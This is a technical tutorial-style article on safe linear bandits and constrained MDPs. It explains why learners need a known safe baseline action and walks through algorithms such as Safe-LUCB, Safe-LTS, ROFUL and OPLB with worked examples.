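# Known safe baseline actions in safe linear bandits and reinforcement learning with cost constraints

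## Why a learner that must be safe from the first round needs prior knowledge

In safe bandit problems and safe reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each action also has an unknown cost that must stay below a fixed limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives two examples. A company can raise engagement by sending more app notifications, but too many drive users to opt out. A drug relieves a symptom, but its side effects must stay tolerable. In both cases, the cost of an untried action is unknown, yet the limit applies even to the first user or patient.

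The requirement to be safe from the first round causes most of the difficulty, because the learner finds out an action's cost by trying it, and that trial may break the limit. Most algorithms in this field avoid the problem by giving the learner a baseline action, $a_0$, that is known in advance to be safe.

### The linear bandit and the Markov decision process

A bandit problem is a repeated choice without lasting consequences. In each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ the learner picks an action and sees a reward, and the next round starts afresh. In a linear bandit every action is a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers (a dose, a frequency, a time of day), and its expected reward is the inner product $\langle a, \theta\rangle$ with an unknown vector $\theta$. The safe version adds a second unknown vector $\gamma$ for the cost. After playing $a_t$ the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost,

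$$R_t = \langle a_t, \theta\rangle + \text{noise}, \qquad C_t = \langle a_t, \gamma\rangle + \text{noise},$$

and it must keep $\langle a_t, \gamma\rangle \le \tau$, where it knows the limit $\tau$. An action that meets this condition is safe. The condition concerns the expected cost, so a single noisy reading above $\tau$ does not make an action unsafe. (*Safety by Design* (2026) takes the stricter line and limits the cost that actually occurs.)

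Linearity lets experience with one action carry over to others, so the learner may be able to judge actions it has never played. The proofs also assume that $\theta$ and $\gamma$ have length at most $S$, that actions have length at most $L$, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with scale $\sigma$. Knowing $S$ also gives the learner some information about safety.

In an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), actions also affect later states. At each step $h$ of an $H$-step episode, the learner observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a random next state whose distribution depends on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action to every state and step. Its value $V_1^{\pi}(s)$ is its expected total reward over an episode that starts in $s$.

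With many states the learner needs some structure to generalise from. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, analysed the linear MDP, in which a known feature map $\phi(s,a)$ turns each pair of state and action into a $d$-dimensional vector, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in that vector. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, treated the cost the same way:

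$$\mathbb{P}_h(\cdot \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu_h(\cdot)\rangle, \quad r_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \theta_h\rangle, \quad c_h(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \gamma_h\rangle,$$

with $\mu_h$, $\theta_h$ and $\gamma_h$ all unknown. For any policy, the expected future reward after a given state and action is then linear in $\phi$ too, so the learner can estimate $d$ weights per step instead of one number for every state. An ordinary table of finitely many states and actions is a special case, with one feature per pair. So is the linear bandit, with $H = 1$. The step up from bandits is still a real one: Jin and colleagues point out that a naive transfer of bandit algorithms to the linear MDP gives losses exponential in $H$.

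In an MDP, unlike in a bandit, an action can respect the limit now but lead to a state where no action does. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines safety backwards from the end of the episode: an action is safe if its cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it can lead to has a safe action.

### Regret, violation and two kinds of limit

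Regret measures how much reward the learner gives up while it learns. In a bandit with a fixed set of actions it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\langle a^\star, \theta\rangle - \langle a_t, \theta\rangle\big),$$

where $a^\star$ is the best *safe* action. In an MDP the sum runs over episodes and compares the value of the best safe policy with the value of the policy played. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round goes to zero.

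An unsafe action can pay more than $a^\star$, so a reckless learner can post a negative regret. The number means little without a second one, the violation:

$$\text{Violation}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\langle a_t, \gamma\rangle - \tau\big]_+ ,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. Rounds below the limit earn no credit. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, call this quantity risk, and they apply the same cut-off to each round's regret, so that a lucrative unsafe round cannot hide a poor one.

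The cut-off matters because many constrained problems lack it. With $\tau = 0.5$, two steps with expected costs 0.2 and 0.8 satisfy a cumulative constraint, which limits the total expected cost (here to 1.0), but the second step violates a per-step constraint by 0.3. In Gangrade and Saligrama's terms, a learner under a cumulative limit can "bank" low-cost rounds to offset later high-cost ones.

Money and fuel use add up over time, so it is natural to limit their total. A drug dose needs a limit at every step, because a low dose on Monday does not make an overdose on Tuesday harmless. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists dose ceilings and minimum distances to obstacles among such limits, and rates per-step limits as much harder to handle than cumulative ones.

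Cancellation can also occur between episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) distinguishes weak measures, under which a cautious episode offsets an unsafe one, from strong measures, under which it does not. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that earlier methods can score well on a weak measure while being unsafe in half of their episodes.

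### From data to an estimated safe set

After $t-1$ rounds the learner fits $\gamma$ by regularised least squares. It picks the vector that best predicts the costs seen so far, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on the vector's squared length:

$$\hat\gamma_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s<t} C_s\, a_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} a_s a_s^{\top}.$$

The matrix $V_t$ is a record of which directions the learner has explored and how often. Around the estimate the learner draws a confidence set, the set of cost vectors still consistent with the data:

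$$\Gamma_t = \big\{\gamma' : \|\gamma' - \hat\gamma_t\|_{V_t} \le \beta_t\big\}, \qquad \beta_t = \sigma\sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S,$$

where $\|v\|_{V}$ stands for $\sqrt{v^{\top} V v}$. Geometrically this is an ellipsoid, thin in directions the learner has tried often and long in the others. The guarantee behind it comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*: with probability at least $1-\delta$ the ellipsoid contains the true vector in every round at once. It holds even though the learner chose each action in the light of earlier results, which breaks the independence that textbook error bars rely on. Safety needs the "every round at once" part, since one miss can be one violation.

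The highest cost that action $a$ could have, given the data, then has a closed form, and the estimated safe set contains the actions for which even that highest cost respects the limit:

$$\text{estimated safe set} = \big\{a : \langle a, \hat\gamma_t\rangle + \beta_t \|a\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le \tau\big\}.$$

The second term is an error bar. Jin and colleagues interpret it as $\beta/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the effective number of observations in the direction of $a$, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data.

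The learner treats reward the opposite way. It scores each action by the highest reward in its confidence set for $\theta$, so that an action it knows little about gets the benefit of the doubt and, sooner or later, a trial. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, name the two scores optimistic reward and pessimistic cost. Some made-up numbers with $\tau = 0.5$ show how they combine:

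| Action | Reward estimate | Cost estimate | Optimistic reward | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.55 ± 0.30 | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.90 ± 0.10 | 0.45 ± 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The learner excludes action C, although it is probably safe and probably the best. Of the remaining two, it plays B, whose reward estimate is lower than A's but far less certain. It can consider C again once related trials have narrowed C's error bar. Until then, the best safe action may lie outside the set the learner chooses from, so the standard proof that optimism keeps regret low does not apply. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, identify this as the main difference from the ordinary analysis.

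Now put $t = 1$ into the formula. There are no data, so $\hat\gamma_1 = 0$ and $V_1 = \lambda I$, and the condition for membership becomes

$$\|a\| \le \frac{\tau}{S + \sigma\sqrt{d\log(1/\delta)/\lambda}}.$$

The learner assumed everything on the right-hand side before it started. If all available actions are longer than this value, the estimated safe set is empty in round one, and the rule cannot select an action.

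### Two actions, two worlds

One might suspect that a cleverer estimator would avoid the empty set. A short argument rules that out for every algorithm.

Suppose a learner has two actions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a cost limit of $\tau = 0.4$. In world 1, the cost vector is $\gamma = (0,1)$, so action 1 costs 0 and action 2 costs 1. In world 2, the cost vector is $\gamma = (1,0)$, so the costs are swapped. Each world has exactly one safe action, and the learner does not know which world it is in.

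The learner makes its first choice before observing anything, so any algorithm plays action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. It violates the limit with probability $1-p$ in world 1 and $p$ in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A guarantee of staying safe with any probability above 1/2, such as 99%, therefore fails in at least one of the worlds.

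More actions can increase the worst-case probability of a violation. Suppose there are $n$ actions and $n$ possible worlds, and a different action is the only safe one in each world. At least one action has probability at most $1/n$ of being chosen in the first round, and in the world where only that action is safe, the learner violates the constraint with probability at least $1 - 1/n$.

The learner needs prior knowledge however long the run is, and even if its cost readings are perfectly accurate, because the first reading arrives only after it has chosen an action. In its review of earlier results, *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) reports that the zero-violation guarantees under noisy feedback assume a known, strictly feasible action, and that a known feasible starting action is assumed even where the learner observes the constraint exactly. The same reasoning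 applies to MDPs, where the first step of the first episode corresponds to round one.

A similar problem arises with reward instead of cost. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. The paper groups the possible solutions by whether they assume that every error is recoverable, let the learner ask a mentor for help, or give it prior knowledge, of which a baseline action is one form.

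### What the prior knowledge has to supply

The argument works only while both worlds remain possible. What follows from it is that the learner needs some choice that is safe in every world it considers possible. (For a guarantee that holds with probability $1-\delta$ the choice may be a lottery, provided that in each world the lottery picks a safe action with that probability. If each world has one unsafe action among a thousand, a blind draw passes at $\delta = 0.001$, for one round.)

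How strict this requirement is depends on what the limit applies to. In their 2020 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues apply it to the average cost of the learner's randomised policy, not to the action the learner draws. In the two-world example, choosing between the actions with a fair coin has an average cost of 0.5 in both worlds. This is safe in both if $\tau = 0.5$, but if $\tau = 0.4$, no mixture of the actions is safe in both.

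The most direct way to meet the requirement is to name a safe action $a_0$, which rules out every environment in which $a_0$ is unsafe. Pacchiano and colleagues (2024) assume a known $a_0$ whose cost $c_0$ is strictly below $\tau$, and call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" because the limit applies from the first round. For MDPs, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) makes the corresponding assumption about a policy, which the learner can use in the first episodes, when uncertainty about costs is highest. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang assume a known safe action in every state.

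The learner needs prior knowledge, but this can be a bound on the parameters instead of a known safe action. If the learner knows that $\|\gamma\| \le S$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\langle a, \gamma\rangle \le S\|a\|$, so every action of length at most $\tau/S$ is safe for every $\gamma$ the bound allows. Amani and colleagues start their 2019 bandit algorithm from such a region. *Safety by Design* doesn't require a named safe action, but it still relies on prior knowledge, because its model assumes that the zero action always has zero cost, and parameter bounds give a first safe interval around it. A bound is not always enough. In the two-world example, $S = 1$ and $\tau/S = 0.4$, but both actions have length 1, so the bound doesn't establish that either is safe.

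A learner that has a safe action in round one may still be unable to learn. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove this for a learner that can always abstain for a reward of zero. If it commits instead, its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily low on inputs far from familiar ones. Suppose that in each of $T$ rounds the input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar point. Committing might then give a reward of 1 every round, or it might lose about $LT$ in a single round, where $L$ here limits how fast the reward can change with distance. A learner that never commits forgoes $T$ in the first case, and one that commits even once loses about $LT$ in the second. Averaged over the two cases, regret grows in proportion to $T$ either way. A learner that only abstains learns nothing, so to make progress it needs room to try something slightly different from the baseline.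 This is why so many papers require positive slack, $\tau - c_0 > 0$, in addition to safety.

### No violation, or violation that grows slowly

The argument above concerns a guarantee that, with high probability, the learner never violates the limit. Gangrade and Saligrama call this hard enforcement and state that it is achievable only with a safe action known beforehand. Their alternative, soft enforcement, needs no such action and lets the learner violate the limit as long as the total violation grows more slowly than $T$.

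The two-world example shows that a guarantee on total violation can be much weaker than a guarantee of safety in every round. Without noise, a learner that guesses wrong sees a cost of 1, switches, and never errs again. Its total violation is 0.6 however long the run lasts, yet no algorithm can eliminate the risk of a wrong first guess. In more complex problems, the total typically grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and there are lower bounds on how slowly it can grow.

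Slow growth in the total violation limits how often bad episodes happen. If the total violation is at most $W$, at most $W/\varepsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. For example, a total of 1,000 over a million episodes allows up to 10,000 episodes, or one in a hundred, to exceed the limit by 0.1. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* accurately describes this as approximate safety in most episodes. That may be acceptable for an app that annoys some of its users. But the bound doesn't restrict when the bad episodes happen, and they are likely to come early, when the learner knows least.

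It also matters whether the learner knows a safe option or one merely exists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, studied a limit on total cost per episode. When the learner knew a strictly safe policy, meaning one whose expected cost is below the limit, they obtained zero violation with high probability. When such a policy existed but the learner did not know it, they obtained a violation that stays bounded.

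Algorithms for these problems therefore differ in why the learner needs a baseline under the kind of limit it faces, where that baseline comes from in practice, and how much of the guarantee still holds when the designer weakens or drops the assumption that a baseline is known.

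## Doing nothing as the safe action: Safe-LUCB and bandits with a zero action

The simplest baseline action is to do nothing. For example, a company can avoid annoying users with notifications by sending none, and a patient can avoid a drug's side effects by not taking it. In a linear bandit, doing nothing is the zero vector, and its expected cost is $\langle 0, \gamma\rangle = 0$ for every cost vector $\gamma$. As long as the limit $\tau$ is positive, the learner has a baseline $a_0 = 0$ with cost $c_0 = 0$ and slack $\tau$ without having to measure anything.

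The drawback of the zero action is that its readings are pure noise, so the learner has to move away from zero, which requires knowing how far is safe.

### The safe region around zero

Safe-LUCB, the algorithm in the 2019 paper by Amani and colleagues, handles this with a bound on the unknown parameters. Its setting has only one unknown vector, $\theta$, which determines both the reward and the cost, the latter through $\gamma = B^{\top}\theta$, where the learner knows the matrix $B$. (The paper minimises losses, so writing it with rewards changes the sign of $B$.) The learner never observes costs directly and works them out from the rewards.

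The learner also knows that $\theta$ has length at most $S$. Since $\langle a, \gamma\rangle = \langle Ba, \theta\rangle$, which is at most $S\,\|Ba\|$ by the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, every action with $\|Ba\| \le \tau/S$ is safe. This is the largest region known to be safe from this bound alone, because any action outside it is unsafe when $\theta$ has length $S$ and points along $Ba$.

If $B$ is the identity and $\tau = 0.5$, the region is a ball of radius 0.25 when $S = 2$ and 0.125 when $S = 4$. The radius depends on the assumed bound $S$, not on the true length of $\theta$. If $\theta$ has length 1, every action of length up to 0.5 is safe, but the learner starts with only a half or a quarter of that radius. Choosing $S$ too small is worse, because the region may then contain unsafe actions and the guarantee can fail in the first round. A careful designer will therefore choose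 a large $S$, which slows learning.

### Random exploration, then safe optimism

For the first $T'$ rounds, Safe-LUCB plays random actions from this region. Amani and colleagues assume that the action set is convex and has zero in its interior, so that the learner can explore in every direction. Suppose again that $B$ is the identity, and that the learner draws actions from the surface of a ball of radius $r = \tau/S$. After enough rounds, with high probability, every eigenvalue of $V_t$, the matrix that records what the learner has explored, is at least $\lambda + r^2T'/(2d)$. Error bars therefore shrink like $1/(r\sqrt{T'})$, so if the radius is halved, the learner must explore four times as long to get the same precision.

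The learner explores before acting optimistically because playing an action can reveal its reward without revealing its cost. Suppose $B$ swaps the two coordinates of an action. The action $(1,0)$ then has expected reward $\theta_1$ and expected cost $\theta_2$. The learner could play it a thousand times and know its reward almost exactly but know nothing about its cost. To learn the cost, it has to play actions that it has no other reason to choose. In the paper's simulations, leaving out the exploration phase led to much higher regret.

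From round $T'+1$ on, the learner plays the action with the highest optimistic reward in the estimated safe set. It computes that set as before, with $Ba$ in place of $a$ and $\hat\theta_t$ in place of $\hat\gamma_t$, and updates it after every round.

The regret in this phase has two sources. One is the usual error in estimating rewards, which adds up to about $\sqrt{T}$. The other, which Amani and colleagues call the regret of safety, arises when the best safe action $a^\star$ is still outside the estimated safe set. How large it is depends on the margin at the best action,

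$$\Delta = \tau - \langle a^\star, \gamma\rangle.$$

This is a different quantity from the baseline's slack, which is $\tau$ here.

Suppose $a^\star$ costs 0.4 and the limit is 0.5, so $\Delta = 0.1$. The estimate of its cost may be too high by one error bar, and the safety test adds another. Once the error bar is at most $\Delta/2$, here 0.05, $a^\star$ is certain to pass. Because error bars shrink like $1/\sqrt{T'}$, this takes a number of exploration rounds that is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$ and grows only logarithmically with $T$. After that the regret of safety disappears, and total regret is about $\sqrt{T}$, as it is without a constraint.

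The exploration phase can be long even though its length grows only logarithmically. For a million rounds in two dimensions, with actions of length up to 1, $\Delta = 0.25$, $\tau = 0.5$, noise of scale 0.1, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the paper's formula gives about 28,000 rounds of exploration if $S = 2$ and about 347,000 if $S = 4$. The looser bound lengthens the phase because it both shrinks the safe region and widens the confidence set.

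### When the best action lies on the limit

If $\Delta = 0$, no error bar is small enough to guarantee that $a^\star$ passes the test. This is a common case, since the most rewarding actions are often those that use up the whole cost allowance. The learner can still play a scaled-down copy, $\alpha a^\star$ with $\alpha < 1$. The copy lies on the straight line from zero to $a^\star$, so a convex action set that contains zero contains the copy too. If $e$ is the error bar on the cost of $a^\star$, the copy is certain to pass the test when

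$$\alpha = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 2e}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $e = 0.05$, the learner can play 83% of the best action and gets 83% of its reward. The share it loses is at most $2e/\tau$, and $e$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T'}$. Constants and logarithms aside, total regret is then

$$T' + \frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}.$$

The first term is the regret from exploring, and the second is the regret from staying slightly too cautious afterwards. They balance at $T' = T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In a run of a million rounds, that means exploring for 10,000 rounds and then losing about 1% in each remaining round, which adds another 10,000 to the regret. For comparison, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

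The learner faces the same bound if $\Delta$ is positive but unknown, because it can't tell when to stop exploring. Amani and colleagues offer a variant, GSLUCB, that keeps a lower estimate of $\Delta$ and stops exploring once it has done enough for that estimate. It did better in simulation, but they give no separate regret bound for it. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) drops the fixed opening phase. Its learner takes a random step of length $\tau/(\|B\|S)$ from zero only in rounds when it still knows too little about some direction. The test for this uses $\Delta$, so the paper's $\sqrt{T}$ bound also requires $\Delta$ to be positive.

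### How later algorithms reached √T

Amani and colleagues left open whether $T^{2/3}$ could be improved. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) made the first improvement the same year, in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*. They gave the cost its own unknown vector $\gamma$ and let the learner see a noisy measurement of the cost after every action. Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, has no exploration phase, and its regret is about $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ even when the best action's cost equals the limit.

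Safe-LTS uses Thompson sampling. In each round it draws a random reward vector near its current estimate and plays the best action for that draw in the estimated safe set. The scaled-down copy of $a^\star$ earns less reward than $a^\star$ by at most $2LS/\tau$ times the error bar of $a^\star$. Safe-LTS therefore widens the spread of its draws around the estimate by a factor of $1 + 2LS/\tau$. With a fixed positive probability, a draw then overestimates the reward in the direction of $a^\star$ by enough to make up for the scaling, and the learner tries that direction. Each trial narrows the error bar, so the next scaled-down copy can be longer.

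This works because each play gives information about both the reward and the cost of an action, so one error bar describes the uncertainty in both. That is no longer true with the coordinate-swapping matrix and no cost readings, and the proof doesn't carry over. The proof still applies to Safe-LUCB's original setting when $B$ is the identity, where it improves the bound from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. Most of the gain over Safe-LUCB therefore depends on measuring cost.

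Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, make fuller use of the zero action. If reward and cost are both linear, the best action in any worthwhile direction is the longest safe one, so the learner's main task is to choose a direction. Their ROFUL algorithm considers every action that respects the limit for at least one cost vector in the confidence set. It picks the most promising of these, which may be unsafe, and shortens it until it passes the pessimistic test. If the chosen action could have a cost as high as 0.8 and the limit is 0.5, the learner scales it to 62.5% of its length. Actions of length up to $\tau/S$ are always allowed, so the algorithm has a safe action in the first round.

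ROFUL's regret is about $d\sqrt{T}/\tau$ wherever the best action lies. The factor $1/\tau$ comes from the baseline's slack, which equals $\tau$ when the baseline has zero cost. The action set can be non-convex as long as it is star-convex, meaning that it contains the line segment from zero to each of its points. In simulations with limits between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than an algorithm that inflates its reward bonus by a fixed factor. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the two did about equally well.

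### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

All of these algorithms limit the expected cost of an action, which may be little comfort to the patient who has a bad reaction. *Safety by Design*, published in August 2026, limits the cost that each round actually produces. The action is a single number between 0 and 1, such as a dose, and the learner sees a vector $X_t$ of the patient's features before choosing it. Reward and cost are

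$$R_t = g(a_t)\big(\langle X_t, \theta\rangle + \text{noise}\big), \qquad C_t = g(a_t)\big(\langle X_t, \gamma\rangle + \text{noise}\big).$$

The learner knows the response curve $g$, which rises from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$. A larger dose raises the average side effects and makes them less predictable, because $g$ multiplies both the average and the noise.

The requirement is that $C_t \le \tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. A dose meets it if

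$$g(a)\Big(\langle X_t, \gamma\rangle + \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big) \le \tau.$$

The second term in the brackets is a safety margin for the noise, and more data doesn't remove it. Even a learner given the exact value of $\gamma$ would have to keep it.

If a patient has $\langle X_t, \gamma\rangle = 0.5$, the limit is 0.5, the noise has scale 0.2 and $\delta = 0.01$, then a full dose has an expected cost of 0.5. A limit on expected cost allows this dose, although with symmetric noise about half of such patients would end up above the limit. The margin for noise is about 0.61, so a limit on realized cost allows only $g(a) \le 0.45$, and the expected cost at the largest allowed dose is 0.23. The margin could be smaller if the noise were known to be Gaussian, because the formula covers every distribution with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

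Before the first patient, the algorithm replaces $\langle X_t, \gamma\rangle$ with the largest value its bounds allow. If that is 1, the initial safe interval is $g(a) \le 0.5/1.61 = 0.31$. The algorithm gives the first patient the dose at the top of this interval, which it can learn from. It gives each later patient the highest dose it can show to be safe, or no dose if even its optimistic estimate of the benefit is negative. It leaves zero-dose rounds out of its estimates because they carry no information. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{T}$, measured against a policy that knows $\theta$ and $\gamma$ but must meet the same limit on realized cost.

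In the paper's experiments, costs exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for an algorithm that limits expected cost. That algorithm was not designed to control individual outcomes, so the comparison mainly shows how much limiting individual costs differs from limiting expected cost. The real-world test used battery data, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. The paper leaves clinical tests for future work.

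The guarantee applies to each round separately. With $\delta = 0.01$, it would allow about 100 of 10,000 patients to exceed the limit. Keeping the chance of even one such case among 10,000 patients below 1% takes $\delta = 10^{-6}$, which lowers the highest dose in the example from $g(a) = 0.45$ to 0.32. (Both figures leave aside the separate, small chance that the confidence set misses $\gamma$.)

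### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A learner can take small steps away from zero only if its actions can vary in size. The learner that Liaw and Plaut study can only abstain, which earns no reward and gives no information, or commit to an existing policy. Because it can't commit partially, it commits only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones.

In their algorithm, the origin is the most familiar input, and an input's distance from it measures how unusual that input is. The learner draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until even an optimistic estimate of the average reward there is negative. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

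With a million rounds, the radius is about 14. If the reward falls by at most 1 per unit of distance, a single commitment inside the ball loses at most about 14. The algorithm therefore limits the size of mistakes but still allows them, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping every action below a cost limit. Some caution of this kind is necessary. Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always commits in round one can have infinite expected regret if the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite.

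For inputs with $n$ features, their regret bound is, up to constants,

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T \cdot \Pr\big(\|x\| \ge \ln T\big).$$

The second term is the reward the learner may forgo by abstaining on distant inputs. The first term grows quickly with the number of features. Even without the logarithms, after a million rounds it is 10,000 for one feature and about 316,000 for ten, so the result is informative only when inputs have few features.

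It also assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that committing is beneficial at the origin, and that the learner knows how quickly rewards can change with distance and how noisy they are. Most importantly, it assumes that abstaining is safe on every input.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

That last assumption is about the environment, which can be easy to miss in the algebra. The zero vector has zero cost in a linear model because the model includes no cost that exists before the learner acts. With a background cost $b$, the expected cost is $b + \langle a, \gamma\rangle$, and the bound $\|\gamma\| \le S$ guarantees safety only for $\|a\| \le (\tau - b)/S$. If $\tau = 0.5$ and $S = 2$, a background cost of 0.3 shrinks the radius of this region from 0.25 to 0.1. At $b = 0.6$ the region is empty, and even doing nothing exceeds the limit.

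Sending no commands is safe for a parked car, but a car in moving traffic would keep going, perhaps towards a queue. Stopping it requires a nonzero action, and an abrupt stop on a motorway is dangerous too. Liaw and Plaut mention self-driving cars and surgical robots as motivation, but their model fits the decision whether to start a trip or an operation better than decisions made during one. Amani and colleagues' example of managing electricity demand has a similar problem, because leaving demand alone is safe only on days when the grid can carry the load.

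In medicine, whether doing nothing is safe depends on what the designer counts as a cost. *Safety by Design* counts toxicity, so a zero dose is always safe in its model. Withholding treatment from a patient who needs it lowers the reward and raises regret, but doesn't violate the limit. Suppose instead that the cost covered all harm to the patient, and that harm fell linearly from 0.8 with no drug to 0.3 with a full dose. With a limit of 0.5, only doses of at least 0.6 of the full dose would be safe, and a learner that started near zero would violate the limit with its first patient.

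In some problems, the cautious choice is to act rather than do nothing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies safe online classification, in which the learner can either run a test or predict the answer without one. The cautious rule is to test whenever a baseline policy would.

The zero action may also be missing from the action set. In a bandit with separate actions, such as three different drugs, each action is its own unit vector, and the learner can't choose a tenth of one. Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) point out that Safe-LTS doesn't directly cover this case, because its proof needs the whole ball of radius $\tau/S$ to be available. Amani and colleagues extend Safe-LUCB to action sets that change from round to round, but they have to assume that each set includes at least one action from the safe region.

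For clinical trials, Moradipari and colleagues (2020) suggest that the baseline should be a treatment doctors have long used and already know to be effective or not. Such a treatment has side effects, so its cost $c_0$ is usually above zero and must be measured beforehand. The learner's margin for exploration is then $\tau - c_0$ instead of $\tau$.

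## A named safe action with room below the limit: OPLB and S-COLTS

A learner that knows one safe action can combine it with an uncertain one and keep the combined cost below the limit, even if it knows nothing about the other actions. The slack $\tau - c_0$ determines how much of the uncertain action it can include.

### Mixing an untested action with the baseline

Suppose the baseline $a_0$ costs $c_0 = 0.2$, the limit is $\tau = 0.5$, and an untested action $a'$ costs at most 1. Because cost is linear, the mixture $(1-\alpha)a_0 + \alpha a'$ costs

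$$(1-\alpha)\,c_0 + \alpha\,\langle a', \gamma\rangle.$$

In the worst case this is $0.2 + 0.8\alpha$, which stays within the limit as long as $\alpha$ is at most 0.375. In general, if $u$ is the highest cost that the data allow for $a'$, and $u$ is above the limit, the largest safe share is

$$\alpha = \frac{\tau - c_0}{u - c_0}.$$

Once data lower $u$ to 0.7, the share can rise to 0.6. When $u$ reaches 0.5, the learner can play $a'$ on its own.

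The learner gets those data from the mixtures. It knows how much of each cost reading comes from the baseline, so it can subtract that part and divide the rest by $\alpha$ to estimate the cost of $a'$. Dividing by $\alpha$ also magnifies the noise, so reaching a given precision takes $1/\alpha^2$ times as many rounds as playing $a'$ directly would, or about 7 times as many for $\alpha = 0.375$. If the baseline's cost were 0.47 instead of 0.2, the first safe share would be only 0.057, and the learner would need about 310 times as many rounds as with direct play.

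With no slack, the formula gives $\alpha = 0$ for every action that might exceed the limit. The learner can repeat the baseline forever without a violation, but it learns nothing about the cost of other actions by doing so.

### How OPLB chooses a policy

Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) turn this argument into an algorithm called OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). In each round, the learner chooses a policy, here a probability distribution over the available actions, and draws an action from it. The limit applies to the policy's expected cost.

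OPLB knows both $a_0$ and $c_0$, and it uses them to reduce what it has to estimate. It splits the lottery's average action into a multiple of the baseline and a remainder $a_\perp$ at right angles to it:

$$a_\pi = x\,a_0 + a_\perp, \qquad \text{cost of } \pi = x\,c_0 + \langle a_\perp, \gamma\rangle.$$

The first part of the cost is known, so the learner subtracts it from each observed cost and estimates only the second part, which has one dimension fewer. A policy's pessimistic cost is $x\,c_0$ plus the highest value of the second part over the confidence set. The safe policy set contains every policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$.

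The policy that always plays $a_0$ has zero remainder, so its pessimistic cost is exactly $c_0$. The safe policy set therefore contains this policy even in the first round, when a set built from parameter bounds alone can be empty. It also contains the mixtures described above. OPLB picks the policy in this set with the highest optimistic reward, draws an action from it, and updates its estimates.

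### Why the reward bonus grows as the slack shrinks

OPLB multiplies the error bar on reward by a factor $\kappa > 1$ because the best safe policy may at first lie outside the safe policy set.

To see how large $\kappa$ must be, let $r^\star$ be the reward of the best safe policy, $r_0$ the reward of the baseline, and $e$ the error bar on the best policy's cost. The best policy costs at most $\tau$, so its pessimistic cost is at most $\tau + 2e$. The learner can therefore mix it with the baseline in a share of at least

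$$\alpha = \frac{\tau - c_0}{\tau - c_0 + 2e}.$$

The mixture earns $(1-\alpha)(r^\star - r_0)$ less than the best policy. In return, the enlarged bonus raises its optimistic reward by at least $(\kappa - 1)\,\alpha e$ above its true reward. The bonus makes up for the loss if

$$(\kappa-1)\,\alpha e \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)(r^\star - r_0).$$

Since $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = 2e/(\tau-c_0)$, the error bar $e$ cancels, leaving

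$$\kappa \ge 1 + \frac{2(r^\star - r_0)}{\tau - c_0}.$$

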